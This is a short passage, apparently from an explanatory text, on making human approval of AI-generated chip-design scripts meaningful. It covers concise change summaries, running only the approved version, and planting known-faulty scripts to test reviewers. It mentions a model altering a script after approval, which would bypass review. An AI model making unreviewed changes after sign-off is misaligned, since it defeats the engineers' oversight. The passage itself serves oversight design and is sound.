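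Approval is only useful if the reviewer can see what the script changes. An engineer who receives a 500-line script and a log without errors will be tempted to approve it. A short list of changed objects, removed timing paths and new exceptions is easier to judge. The system should then run exactly the version the engineer approved, because nobody has reviewed any correction the model makes afterwards. To test the reviews, the company can occasionally add a script with a known fault to the queue, block it from reaching the live design, and record whether the reviewer notices the fault.
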